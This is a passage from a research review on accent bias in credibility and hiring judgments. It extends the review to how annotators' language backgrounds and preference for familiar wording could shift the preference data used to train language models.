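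When the woman mentioned the money, listeners trusted all three versions about equally, although they found the accented ones much harder to understand. When she left it out, they distrusted the native speaker most, rating her 5.22 on a scale where 7 is least trustworthy, compared with 4.81 for the accented version and 4.18 for the version with errors. Asked why she had not mentioned the money, 85% of listeners suspected the native speaker of deception, compared with 54% when her English had errors. *The pragmatics of foreign accents* (Ip and Papafragou, 2023) found similar leniency in a story where the omission was not deceptive.

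When listeners mentally correct a speaker's apparent slip, they change what they think the speaker meant, so they believe the claim more only if the corrected version is more plausible. This could often happen in conversation. It should matter less in a trivia task, because few statements have an obvious slip to correct and the speaker is usually reading from a script.

### Hiring and the case for prejudice

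In hiring experiments, participants rated candidates with a standard accent, the pronunciation with official and media prestige, as more hireable than candidates with other accents. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined 139 effect sizes from experiments with 4,576 participants and found an average difference of 0.47 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a standard-accented candidate would be higher than one of a non-standard-accented candidate about 63% of the time.

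The researchers used differences between the experiments to compare two explanations for the bias. If employers worry about communication, the bias should be larger when a candidate is harder to understand or the job involves a lot of talking. If employers are prejudiced, the bias should be larger against candidates they see as lower in status, even when those candidates are easy to understand.

*A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) later tested many of the same factors with 7,596 participants and found almost the same average bias, 0.46 standard deviations.

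| Factor | Spence and colleagues | Maindidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the candidate was to understand | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| How much speaking the job required | More bias for jobs with high communication demands | No reliable effect |
| Type of accent | More bias against foreign than regional accents | No reliable effect |
| Candidate's gender | More bias against women | More bias against women |
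| Perceptions of the candidate | More bias where the candidate seemed lower in status | More bias where interviewers saw accented candidates as less competent and, to a lesser extent, less warm |

The result in the first row is the strongest evidence against the processing-difficulty account, and the two analyses agree on it. The gender result also fits that account poorly, since there is no reason to think that an accent makes women harder to understand than men. Jessica Spence, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), reports that men were rated equally whatever their accent. She suggests that people expect women to be good communicators and so penalise them more for an accent.

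The bias was larger for jobs that require a lot of speaking, which supports the communication explanation, but this difference did not appear in the later analysis. A prejudiced employer might also use the speaking demands of such a job as an excuse. The link with perceived status is weaker evidence for prejudice than it looks, because a participant who dislikes a candidate may rate her lower on both intelligence and hireability.

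*Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people acting as employers heard clips that either revealed or masked a worker's accent. They rated accented workers as less capable in verbal reasoning and also in mathematics, though trouble understanding someone's speech is a poor reason to doubt their mathematical ability. The gap persisted even after the employers received information about the worker's test score.

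Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that interviewers who spoke a non-standard variety themselves were no less biased than other interviewers. This suggests that prejudice in hiring is not simply loyalty to one's own group, although those interviewers may have spoken a different variety from the candidates.

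### Whether hard listening lowers opinions of the speaker

Despite the hiring results, difficulty in understanding a speaker can affect how people see them. In *I Don't Like You Because You're Hard to Understand*, Dragojevic and Giles (2016) played people a story in a standard American or a Punjabi accent, with or without white noise. The noise made the story harder to follow, put listeners in a worse mood and lowered their ratings of the speaker. Difficulty alone harmed the speaker's image, as it did with the scientists' poorly recorded talks.

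The accent itself had a narrower effect. Listeners rated the American accent higher on solidarity (traits such as friendliness) but rated both accents equally on status (traits such as intelligence).

The follow-up, *The fluency principle* (Dragojevic, Giles and colleagues, 2017), found the reverse pattern. Each of its two experiments compared mild and heavy versions of one foreign accent, recorded by the same man. The researchers told listeners which country he came from, so everyone placed him in the same group. In the Punjabi experiment, 96 students rated his status at an average of 4.81 out of 7 when his accent was mild and 4.40 when it was heavy. In the Mandarin experiment, the averages from 179 students were 4.58 and 4.32. Solidarity ratings fell by 0.19 points in both experiments, but neither drop was statistically significant.

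Ratings of how hard the man was to understand accounted statistically for his lower status ratings. Ratings of how typical he was of his group did not, which counts against the idea that heavy accents simply bring stereotypes more strongly to mind. But the same listeners rated his status and then his clarity, so a low opinion of him could have affected both. They had also just tried to fill in 12 missing words from his story, a task the researchers included to make difficulties in understanding more noticeable. The Mandarin result was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

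If being hard to understand lowers a speaker's perceived status, then the link between status and hiring bias could partly reflect that difficulty. But candidates who were harder to understand should then have faced more bias, and neither hiring meta-analysis found that they did.

### Doubting the speaker without doubting the statement

Background noise lowered ratings of the speaker in the 2016 study, but it did not lower truth ratings in Souza and Markman's experiments. The comparison is imperfect because Souza and Markman had no noise-free recordings. Still, opinions of speakers might change more than belief in their statements.

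A listener rating a stranger's intelligence has little to go on except her voice. A listener rating a trivia statement can also consider whether it sounds plausible, and may think the speaker is only guessing anyway. Suppose that a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and that a speaker knows the answer 20% of the time and is otherwise right by luck half the time. The chance that she is right is

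0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60.

If an accent leads the listener to think the speaker knows the answer only 15% of the time, the chance that her statement is true becomes 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575. The listener's estimate of her knowledge has fallen by a quarter, but belief in the statement has fallen by only 2.5 percentage points. Under the messenger instruction, the speaker's knowledge should not matter, so the difference should be zero.

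These invented figures show how accent bias can be large in hiring but very small in truth ratings. Speakers are less protected from bias when they are arguing a case. In an experiment by Roessel (2019), people rated job candidates with strong accents so much lower that the quality of the candidates' arguments no longer mattered.

### Could leniency and difficulty cancel out?

Leniency might be hiding the effects of difficulty and prejudice in the many experiments that found no difference between native and foreign speakers. Lorenzoni and colleagues suggest that both processing difficulty and the speaker's identity affect ratings. In the simplest version, the effects add up:

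accented rating − native rating = leniency − difficulty − prejudice.

The Lithuanian's advantage was 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and at most about 2.5, so leniency could mask a small effect of difficulty but not one of about five points, like the one in the 2010 experiment. A real accent might evoke more leniency than a name and a flag, since it reminds listeners of the speaker's background in every sentence.

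Leniency would also have had to cancel out difficulty exactly for each accent in Stocker's Swiss surveys, and those accents differed greatly in intelligibility. Prejudice is even less likely to be part of this balance, at least in the British replication, where listeners with stronger stereotypes about Polish migrants did not show a larger gap between accents.

Telling listeners that a speaker is only a messenger should remove their leniency about the speaker's knowledge but not the effort of listening. If these two effects normally cancel out, accented statements should score lower than native ones with the instruction and about the same without it. Existing results allow a rough test of this prediction. The results from Chicago and Prague, where listeners received the instruction, and from Texas, where the researchers do not mention it, fit the prediction. The 2021 experiment with Polish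 accents conflicts with it. That experiment found the largest gap of all, even though its instructions apparently encouraged listeners to judge the statements as they would a witness's.

A proper test would change one influence at a time while using the same voices.

| Change or analysis | If leniency and difficulty cancel | If neither affects belief |
|---|---|---|
| Add the messenger instruction | Accented statements score lower than native ones | No gap |
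| Show the words on screen as the speaker talks | Accented statements score higher than native ones | No gap |
| Compare each listener's gap on odd- and even-numbered statements | Listeners with a large gap on one half tend to have one on the other | No consistent differences between listeners |

Showing the words makes the speech easier to follow, but the speaker still sounds foreign, so listeners should still be lenient. Comparing odd and even statements needs no new experiment. Listeners probably differ in how lenient they are and how much effort they need to follow an accent, so even if the average gap is zero, some should consistently favour accented speakers and others native ones. The comparison would not detect the two effects if they cancelled out exactly in every listener, but that seems unlikely.

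If ratings of speech vary as much as those in the Lithuanian study, such a study would need about 190 listeners in each group, each rating 80 statements, to detect a 1.5-point change in the gap with 80% power. It would also need many speakers for each accent.

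## Regional accents and dialect prestige

Speakers of another dialect grew up with the language, so listeners have no learner's mistakes to excuse, but their accent may still be unfamiliar or have low prestige. Testing listeners from the regions where each accent is spoken helps separate these two influences. In one such experiment in Spain, listeners from Madrid and the Canary Islands believed news items slightly less when they heard them in a Canarian accent. This suggests an effect of prestige rather than unfamiliarity, but the result is fragile. Another Spanish experiment found no difference between local and Latin American accents, and Turkish listeners found speakers with non-standard accents more truthful.

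### News in Madrid and Canarian accents

*From accent to content* used 40 invented news items of about 65 words each. Two women from Madrid and two from the Canary Islands recorded all of them in the style of a news bulletin. Each listener heard every item once, 20 in each accent, and rated it from 0 ("totally false") to 5 ("totally authentic"). The researchers rotated the items among the four voices so that neither accent had the more plausible news.

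The researchers told listeners that some items came from real news sources and that the research team had made up the rest, so the speakers' own knowledge was irrelevant, as with the messenger instruction. Listeners answered a comprehension question after each item, and the main analysis used only their ratings of items for which they answered correctly. It covered 158 people recruited at two universities, 79 from each region.

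The three explanations predict different gaps between the accents. In this table, a positive gap means that listeners believed the Madrid accent more.

| If only this affected belief | Gap among Madrid listeners | Gap among Canarian listeners |
|---|---|---|
| In-group preference | Positive | Negative |
| Processing difficulty | Positive | Negative but smaller, because they often hear the Madrid accent |
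| Stereotypes about the accents | Positive | Positive |

The researchers expected the stereotype pattern because of Spain's history. Under Franco's dictatorship, schools corrected regional pronunciation, and Canarians who wanted to work in state radio had to take courses to change their accents. Canarians have since come to value their own speech more, but Spaniards still rate the Castilian accent of central Spain as the most prestigious.

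Items in the Madrid accent averaged 3.12 and those in the Canarian accent 3.04 (p = 0.046). This gap is 1.6% of the scale, about a third the size of the gaps in the first Chicago experiment. It did not differ reliably between the two groups of listeners (p = 0.60).

If Canarian listeners really do doubt news in their own accent, neither unfamiliarity nor a preference for their own group can explain it. The most obvious remaining explanation is the accent's reputation, but Canarians need not think of each other as unreliable. Islanders are used to Castilian newsreaders, so when they have to tell real news from invented news, a Canarian voice may sound less like a real bulletin. This association would still result from the accent's low prestige in the past, but it might not affect how they judge other kinds of statement.

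### How fragile the Canarian result is

The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the study's Bayes factor is less favourable. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

P(data if accent matters) / P(data if it does not) = 0.825.

A Bayes factor of 0.825 means the data fit the hypothesis of no effect slightly better. Someone who initially gave the two hypotheses equal odds should now put the probability that accent matters at 0.825/1.825, or 45%. The two statistics can disagree because the p-value measures only how surprising the gap would be if accent had no effect, whereas the Bayes factor also depends on how well the alternative predicts such a small gap.

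The result also depends on whom the researchers excluded. They left out people who had lived outside their home region for five years or more, a rule they chose before collecting the data but did not register publicly. With other cut-offs, the p-value ranged from 0.05 to 0.09.

The small number of voices is a bigger problem. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that speakers with the same accent differ in how convincing they sound by about 3% of the scale, or 0.17 points here. With two voices for each accent, the choice of speakers adds an error of

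0.17 × √(1/2 + 1/2) = 0.17 points,

which is twice the observed gap. The researchers' analysis averaged each listener's ratings across voices and made no allowance for this error.

They reply that a difference in how pleasant the voices sounded is unlikely to explain the result, because in earlier surveys both islanders and other Spaniards rated the Canarian accent as more pleasant. This evidence applies to the accent in general and does not rule out a quirk in one of these four voices. Two of the surveys support the prestige explanation more directly, because people who found Canarian speech more pleasant still rated speakers from Madrid higher on education, intelligence and type of job.

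Whether the islanders shared the bias at all is also uncertain. The reported statistics imply that the gaps in the two groups differed by about 0.04 points, with a standard error of about 0.08. The islanders' gap was therefore between 0.06 and 0.10 points, with a standard error of nearly 0.06, so it would not be statistically significant on its own.

If only the Madrid listeners doubted the Canarian accent, by 0.16 points, the average gap would still be 0.08, and the two groups would differ by 0.16. A difference that large is at least one and a half standard errors from the observed one, so it is unlikely but possible. Processing difficulty could produce this pattern if islanders heard the Madrid accent so often that it took them no extra effort. A Bayes factor of 4.9 in favour of equal gaps is moderate evidence against such a difference.

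### A radio appeal and a witness statement

An earlier and much larger experiment found a bias mainly among listeners from Madrid. In *The effects of accent, differentiation, and stigmatization on spokesperson credibility*, Reinares Lara, Martín Santana and Muela Molina (2016) played 987 radio listeners a programme containing an advertisement in either a standard or a local accent. Overall, listeners rated the standard accent as the most credible. *From accent to content* reports that Madrid listeners rated the Canarian accent as less credible, and that islanders' ratings showed a difference in the same direction, but not a reliable one.

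*Influence of radio spokesperson gender and vocal pitch on advertising effectiveness* (Martín-Santana, Reinares-Lara and Reinares-Lara, 2017) appears to describe the same experiment. People heard a five-minute recording at home and believed their task was to evaluate the programme. The advertisement was a 20-second appeal for blood donors.

Prestige, familiarity and group loyalty would all lead the Madrid listeners to favour the standard accent, so their ratings do not help to choose between these explanations. Among the islanders, loyalty to their own group could have offset the effect of prestige.

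*From accent to content* suggests that the islanders showed no reliable bias in 2016 because each person heard only one accent, so nothing reminded them of the contrast between accents. But the two experiments also measured different things. *How does the radio spokesperson's voice influence credibility?* (2017), which also reports on 987 listeners and a blood-donation advertisement, measured credibility as the speaker's attractiveness, expertise and trustworthiness. These are opinions of a speaker, and an appeal to give blood contains few claims that anyone would call false. The radio experiment is therefore better evidence about who makes a credible spokesperson than about which statements people believe.

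A British experiment suggests that an accent's prestige can affect credibility even when people hear only one accent. Frumkin and Thompson (2020) showed each of 90 people one of three videos of an eyewitness giving evidence in a criminal trial. People rated the witness as more accurate and credible when the accent was Received Pronunciation, Britain's traditional prestige accent, than when it was Multicultural London English. A witness is the source of the claim, unlike someone reading out trivia, so doubts about the witness are also a reason to doubt the testimony.

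### Latin American accents in Barcelona

Frances, Costa and Baus (2018), in *On the effects of regional accents on memory and credibility*, tried to keep differences in prestige small by choosing Latin American accents that Spaniards tend not to associate with low status. They recorded ten speakers with the local accent of Barcelona and ten from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Peru. All the listeners came from Spain, so the experiments could not compare them with Latin American listeners.

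In the credibility experiment, 25 people heard 60 trivia statements, half of them true, and rated each from 1 (false) to 9 (true). True statements averaged 5.14 in the local accent and 5.09 in the Latin American accents, and false statements averaged 4.80 and 4.78. Listeners noticed the accents, rating the Latin American speakers 7.07 out of 9 for accentedness and the local speakers 1.90. But they found both groups about equally easy to understand, at 7.86 and 8.01 out of 9.

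Sounding like an outsider was therefore not enough to make a speaker's statements noticeably less believable. The reported standard errors suggest that the average gap was at most about 0.3 points. That rules out gaps as large as those in the first Chicago experiment, which would be about 0.4 points on this scale, but not one as small as the Canarian gap, which would be 0.13 points.

*From accent to content* suggests two reasons why the Barcelona experiment found no effect: the accents had similar prestige, and short trivia statements gave listeners less time to notice an accent than a news item does. The accentedness ratings make the second reason less convincing. A lack of contrast between accents cannot explain the result, because each listener heard a mixture of accents, not only one as *From accent to content* states.

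Frances and colleagues also tested whether people listen less carefully to speakers from elsewhere. In a 2012 study, Lev-Ari and Keysar had found that people remembered foreign-accented speech in less detail when they were listening only to understand it. They argued that listeners expect non-native speakers to make mistakes and so pay less attention to their exact words. In Frances and colleagues' Barcelona experiment, 28 people who expected comprehension questions remembered statements equally well in both accents, as did 42 others who knew a memory test was coming. This supports the idea that listeners do not treat speakers of another dialect as learners, though the experiment included no foreign accent for comparison.

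In their last experiment, another 25 people heard 60 statements and then read them, half unchanged and half with a different last word. They rated the unchanged statements as truer than the altered ones by 2.03 points after hearing them in the local accent, and by 1.62 points after hearing them in a Latin American one. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, but with so few people the estimate is imprecise.

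The altered statements also make the result hard to interpret. Someone who had heard that the French called tomatoes "the apple of love" might later read that they called potatoes by that name. Anyone who remembered the original would have good reason to reject the new version. The altered statements averaged 4.1, while the statements that listeners in the credibility experiment heard for the first time averaged about 4.95. Some of the apparent gain from repetition therefore probably reflects memory of the original statements rather than easier processing.

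The prestige explanation predicts the Barcelona results for accents of similar standing, and the processing-difficulty account predicts them for accents that are equally easy to understand. The results count mainly against simple in-group preference, as does the finding by Wetzel and colleagues that unfamiliar native accents did not reduce belief in their French experiment.

### Personal stories in Turkish

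In her master's thesis, *Lost in Pronunciation*, Kuyucu (2025) compared prestige, group status and processing difficulty in one experiment. She asked 137 adults who spoke standard Turkish to listen to eight speakers, a man and a woman for each of four groups. The speakers read stories, written for the study, about something that had supposedly happened to them the previous summer. Names such as Franco for an Italian helped listeners recognise where the speakers came from.

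In a pilot test, listeners found the Italian and Eastern Anatolian accents about equally hard to understand, but rated Italians much higher in status than Eastern Anatolians (4.56 against 3.12 out of 7). These accents let Kuyucu derive different predictions from the three explanations.

| Speakers | Prestige of the standard accent predicts | Group status predicts | Processing difficulty predicts |
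|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Turkish | More belief | More belief | More belief |
| Standard Turkish with added noise | More belief | More belief | Less belief |
| Italian accent | Less belief | More belief | Less belief |
| Eastern Anatolian accent | Less belief | Less belief | Less belief |

Listeners rated each story from 1 ("definitely a lie") to 7 ("definitely true"). Kuyucu used the Akaike information criterion, a measure of model fit on which lower values are better, to compare the three ways of dividing the speakers. Dividing them into standard and non-standard accents fitted best, scoring 3,940 against about 3,963 for each of the other two.

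Listeners rated the stories in non-standard accents as more truthful than those in standard accents, by 0.39 points, or 6.5% of the scale. This contradicts the theory behind the best-fitting model, which predicted that people would believe the standard accent more. The model's fit shows only that the distinction between standard and non-standard accents best matched the ratings.

Kuyucu attributes the reversal to warmth. Listeners rated standard speakers as more competent and non-standard speakers as warmer, and they rated stories as more truthful when the speaker seemed to have more of either quality. Multiplying each difference between the accents by its link with truthfulness gives

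competence: 0.31 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10 points in favour of standard accents

warmth: 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 points in favour of non-standard accents.

In this analysis, non-standard speakers gained as much from seeming warmer as they lost from seeming less competent, so their overall advantage of 0.33 points remains entirely unexplained. *Compensation In Accent Perception*, a conference abstract (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), likewise attributes the advantage to greater warmth, but the figures in the thesis support only the weaker claim that warmth made up for the loss from seeming less competent. The warmth score also included a rating of how sincere the speaker seemed, which is close to asking whether the story was true.

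Each speaker told only one story, so a believable story could have made its speaker's accent seem more credible. Kuyucu pilot-tested the stories and replaced the two least believable, but her model did not allow for differences between speakers or stories.

The noise condition is weak evidence against the processing-difficulty account. Listeners judged the standard recordings similarly with and without noise, but the noise was very quiet. Kuyucu's check on ease of understanding combined the noisy recordings with the accented ones, so it did not show that the noise alone made speech harder to follow.

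An earlier Turkish experiment found the opposite with one of the same accents. According to Kuyucu, she and Mouratidis found in 2023 that listeners considered science news less plausible in an Eastern Anatolian accent than in a standard one. She suggests that competence matters more when people judge factual claims, and warmth when they judge personal stories. A speaker can get science wrong through lack of knowledge, but an account of their own summer is unlikely to be false unless they are lying. The small Canarian gap fits this distinction because it also concerned news.

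The Italian and Eastern Anatolian speakers seemed more truthful, which is evidence against a general rule that people disbelieve unfamiliar or difficult speech, and equally against a rule that people always believe prestigious accents more. Difficulty might still lower belief in some settings, but supporters of this explanation would have to specify in advance when a good impression of the speaker will outweigh it.

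To test Kuyucu's explanation, the same speakers would have to read both science news and personal stories, with each text read in every accent. The listeners would have to include people from Eastern Anatolia. If they too doubted the science news in their own accent but believed the personal stories, unfamiliarity could not explain either result.

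## How annotators' language backgrounds could change which response wins

If annotators favour familiar wording, and their language backgrounds make different wording familiar, the mix of annotators that a company hires could decide which of two closely matched responses wins. Each step is plausible, but the accent experiments do not establish that an annotator's first language affects which AI response she prefers, and we can't tell from the argument alone how large the effect is, or even its direction.

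### From accented speech to written responses

Like an accent in speech, vocabulary, idiom, spelling, syntax and dialect can make text feel familiar or strange without changing the facts. A British reader may pause at "elevator" and an American at "lift". Many Indian readers know "prepone", which means to move a meeting to an earlier time, but other English speakers may never have seen it. A reader can reread a difficult sentence, so any strain may matter less than it does to a listener who hears it once. But an unknown idiom can also hide part of the meaning, which is a good reason to find a response less helpful.

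Language models usually write the responses that annotators compare. For example, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons between responses from 17 language models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. An annotator who knows that a machine wrote the text has no reason to distrust the writer as a foreigner or to excuse mistakes as a learner's, so language background is most likely to matter through how familiar the annotator finds the wording.

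Most of the accent experiments asked native listeners to judge foreign speakers, but an annotator may be a learner of English judging fluent English. If she trusts text more when it is easier to read, she should favour wording she knows well. But non-native listeners in some accent studies believed native speakers more, so she might trust whichever response sounds more native, even if it is harder to read.

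### How companies recruit and screen annotators

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how annotators were recruited for a dataset that Meta built. Annotators rated responses in 47 language varieties, including American, Australian, British and Indian English. An outside vendor checked their identity and location and, when possible, recruited them from places where the language was in general use. They had to pass the vendor's fluency certification wherever they lived. The researchers also hired expert annotators, who each had a 30-minute language interview.

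That project was about native-like language, so strict screening was to be expected. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for a broader dataset. They required language fluency for the multilingual part but had no extra entry requirement for the general part, which makes up 46% of the samples. Annotators still had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, which is itself a modest test of English.

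Researchers often use annotators' location as a proxy for their language background. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, used about 1,000 annotators based in the United States. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, wanted participants who resembled the people companies often hire to rate text. They recruited 400 people from Global South countries where English has official status or is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, and added two questions to check proficiency.

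An annotator's country, first language, English variety and proficiency can vary independently. For example, an annotator in Nairobi might have spoken Swahili at home and gone to school in English, and might now read Kenyan newspapers and be able to pass a demanding English test. A recruiter who records only her country cannot distinguish her from a neighbour who grew up speaking English, and a fluency test might not distinguish them either. But the four attributes could affect her choices differently. The variety she reads determines which spellings and idioms look normal to her, while her proficiency determines how much effort a long sentence takes. Her first language may make some English words easier because they resemble words she already knew.

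Two people from one country may also disagree about how good a piece of English writing is. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) compared the scores that two raters per country gave to generated stories. The raters' scores correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 for stories in Indonesian, but as low as 0.2 for stories in English, and at zero for the fluency of the English stories in the Egyptian set. The Chinese raters still agreed fairly well on English stories, at 0.6 to 0.9. The paper suggests that differences in dialect may be partly responsible, along with taste, since one rater may prefer concise English and another elaborate phrasing. Two raters per country are too few to tell whether that is right. Correlations also fall when all the stories deserve similar scores, which could easily happen if the models' English was uniformly fluent.

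### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators tend to prefer conventional text, a preference they call typicality bias. They base the idea partly on processing fluency and partly on other findings, such as people's tendency to like things they have encountered before. They wanted to explain why language models trained on human preferences often repeat nearly the same answer, such as one stock joke about coffee.

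They write the reward, the score that reflects what annotators prefer, as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here x is the user's request, y is a response, and r_true is how useful that response really is. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, one not yet trained on human preferences, would produce that response. The base model has learned from a vast amount of text, so a high probability means the wording is typical. The weight α measures how much annotators reward typical wording, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to a given request.

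To estimate α, the researchers used helpfulness and correctness ratings from the HelpSteer series. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same request and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. If a response went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

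The association is clear, but equally correct responses can differ in quality. A clumsy or confusing one will tend to be both less typical and less helpful. Length may contribute too. Later words in a long response are often easier to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the response's average predictability, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that annotators choose longer responses disproportionately often. The estimate of α therefore probably reflects some reasonable preferences and some unrelated biases.

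*Verbalized Sampling* also tested how often five base models gave a higher probability to the response that annotators had preferred. They did so 56% to 61% of the time for HelpSteer2, where people gave the ratings, and 57% to 60% of the time for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. The similar figures raise the same doubt, because although GPT-4 may have learned human tastes from human text, typical responses may also have been somewhat better.

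The estimate also gives a single α for all annotators. Judging by the number of pairs, the ratings probably came from the first dataset in the series, *HelpSteer* (2023), for which Scale AI supplied about 200 annotators. The analysis did not divide the annotators by language background, so it cannot show whether different groups favour different wording.

### When familiarity differs between groups

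The equation uses one base model to represent what everybody finds typical. To allow for different readers, replace that measure with the familiarity of the text to group g. The chance that a member of the group chooses response A over response B is then

P(A | g) = σ(quality gap + α × familiarity gap for g).

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Both gaps are A minus B, so the noise term cancels.

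All the figures in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that A and B are equally good and α is 0.5. A is more familiar to group 1, with a gap of +1, and B is more familiar to group 2, with a gap of −1. Members of group 1 choose A with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and members of group 2 with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. If group 1 makes up 70% of the annotators, A wins

0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.38 ≈ 55%

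of the comparisons. A reward model that gives each response a single score will fit this result by scoring A higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. If the company hires the two groups in the opposite proportions, the same model will score B higher.

| Share of annotators in group 1 | A chosen | Fitted reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62% | +0.50 |
| 70% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
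| 0% | 38% | −0.50 |

A small gap in reward can make a large difference to what the trained model writes. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(reward gap/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the base model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so the trained model writes A 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so other differences between responses may outweigh the effect.

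*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar result for answers that agree with the user's views. Under idealised assumptions, whether training moves the model towards or away from such answers depends only on the sign of the annotators' average bias. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of their average preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias.

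The example probably exaggerates the differences in familiarity. The published figures imply that the standard deviation in typicality was about 0.6 among the pairs with equal correctness, so a gap of 1 is unusually large. The example also assumes that the groups' gaps are exactly opposite. With gaps of +0.2 and −0.2, the groups would choose A 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, and a 70/30 mix would choose it 51% of the time.

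Quality control could enlarge the effect. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. A majority vote among five annotators, a simpler rule with a similar tendency, would raise A's share of wins in the 70/30 example from 55% to 59% and the fitted gap from 0.20 to 0.37. *HelpSteer2* also removed judgments from annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Some of them were no doubt careless, but a careful annotator from a small language group could also disagree consistently with the others.

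### What second-language readers might prefer

The model does not predict which response will feel familiar to someone who learned English later, and there are at least three reasonable but conflicting guesses.

Second-language readers might prefer plain words, which they see most often and can read quickly. They might instead prefer formal vocabulary, because they learned English from textbooks and exams. Readers taught this way may find "postpone" easier than "put off", whose meaning they can't work out from its parts, and may see nothing odd in formal words that language models overuse, such as "delve". Second-language readers might also pay less attention to wording and rely on length and layout, which they can judge with little knowledge of English.

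*JuICE* (2026) offers weak support for the idea that wording matters less in a second language. Its annotators looked for errors in responses written in English and in local languages such as Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Language errors made up a much larger share of the errors they marked in the local-language responses than in the English ones. The annotators may have been less alert to awkward English, but the models may also have written better in English than in the local languages, as the paper suggests.

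| Second-language readers favour | Response that should win | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | Common words, short sentences, few idioms | The preference fades as proficiency rises |
| Formal school vocabulary | Textbook words in place of idioms and phrasal verbs | The preference depends on schooling and persists in proficient readers |
| Length and layout | Longer text with headings, lists and bold type | Rewording matters less to them than to native readers, and layout matters more |

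If some second-language annotators prefer plain words and others prefer formal ones, their preferences may cancel out. In that case, knowing that 70% of a pool learned English as a second language would not help predict which responses the pool favours.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could write each response in a plain and a formal version with the same facts, length and layout. They could then vary length and layout while keeping the wording as similar as possible. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures such features by counting characters, line breaks and bold markers, and the same counts would work here. Annotators would need to take a proficiency test and report their first language, the age at which they learned English, the language of their schooling and the variety of English they usually read. The most informative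 comparison would be between people in the same country who differ in only one of these ways.

The researchers would also have to measure familiarity separately, for example by asking other members of each group how natural the texts sound. In the formula, α and the familiarity gap appear only as a product. If group 1 chooses A more often than group 2 does, the researchers cannot tell from the choices alone whether A is more familiar to group 1 or whether group 1 relies more on familiarity.

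*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) has a useful design, although it covers a different task. The same five people judged whether a statement followed from a caption and later whether it followed from the matching photograph. Each time they gave an answer, a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 6. Asking the same annotators to judge the plain and formal versions of a response, and to explain their choices, would likewise keep many differences between people out of the comparison. The confidence ratings might help less. They averaged about 5.4 when all five people agreed and about 4.7 when the group split three to two, so annotators who prefer opposite responses may both feel fairly sure.

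Comparing choices made early and late in a session would also help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses whether an annotator's judgments shift with her state as she works. If reading in a second language is more tiring, reliance on length and layout should grow faster over a session among annotators working in their second language.

Small effects would take a lot of data to detect. If one group chose A 52.5% of the time and another chose it 47.5% of the time, researchers would need nearly 1,600 independent choices from each group to detect the difference with 80% power. In practice they would need more, because the same people and texts would recur and the choices would not be fully independent.

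### Guidelines and fact-checking

Familiarity matters most when the responses are otherwise close. Suppose annotators check the facts and find a serious error in B, which creates a quality gap of 2 in favour of A. With the familiarity gaps from the original example, group 1 now chooses A 92% of the time and group 2 chooses it 82% of the time. The groups still differ, but A wins whatever the mix of the two groups. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to search the web to check claims, which should have this effect on factual questions but would do little for a poem or a letter of condolence.

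Clear guidelines might reduce α by directing annotators' attention to accuracy and completeness. After a pilot in five languages, Whitehouse and colleagues clarified their guidelines, and the share of paired ratings of local tone within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84%. They had also improved the requests and the rating tool, so the guidelines may explain only part of the increase. In Italian, agreement fell from 79% to 71%. Higher agreement also doesn't prove there is less bias, because annotators can share a preference for familiar wording.

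Guidelines can even require such a preference. The fluency guidelines in *MENLO* list "improper regional variants", such as confusing "lift" and "elevator", among the signs of a major failure. A British annotator who marks down "elevator" in a response meant for British users is following instructions, and those users may well agree with her. Rules like this could make annotators from different backgrounds choose more alike, but the company would then be deciding which variety of English to favor.

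## Evidence from people and models rating written text

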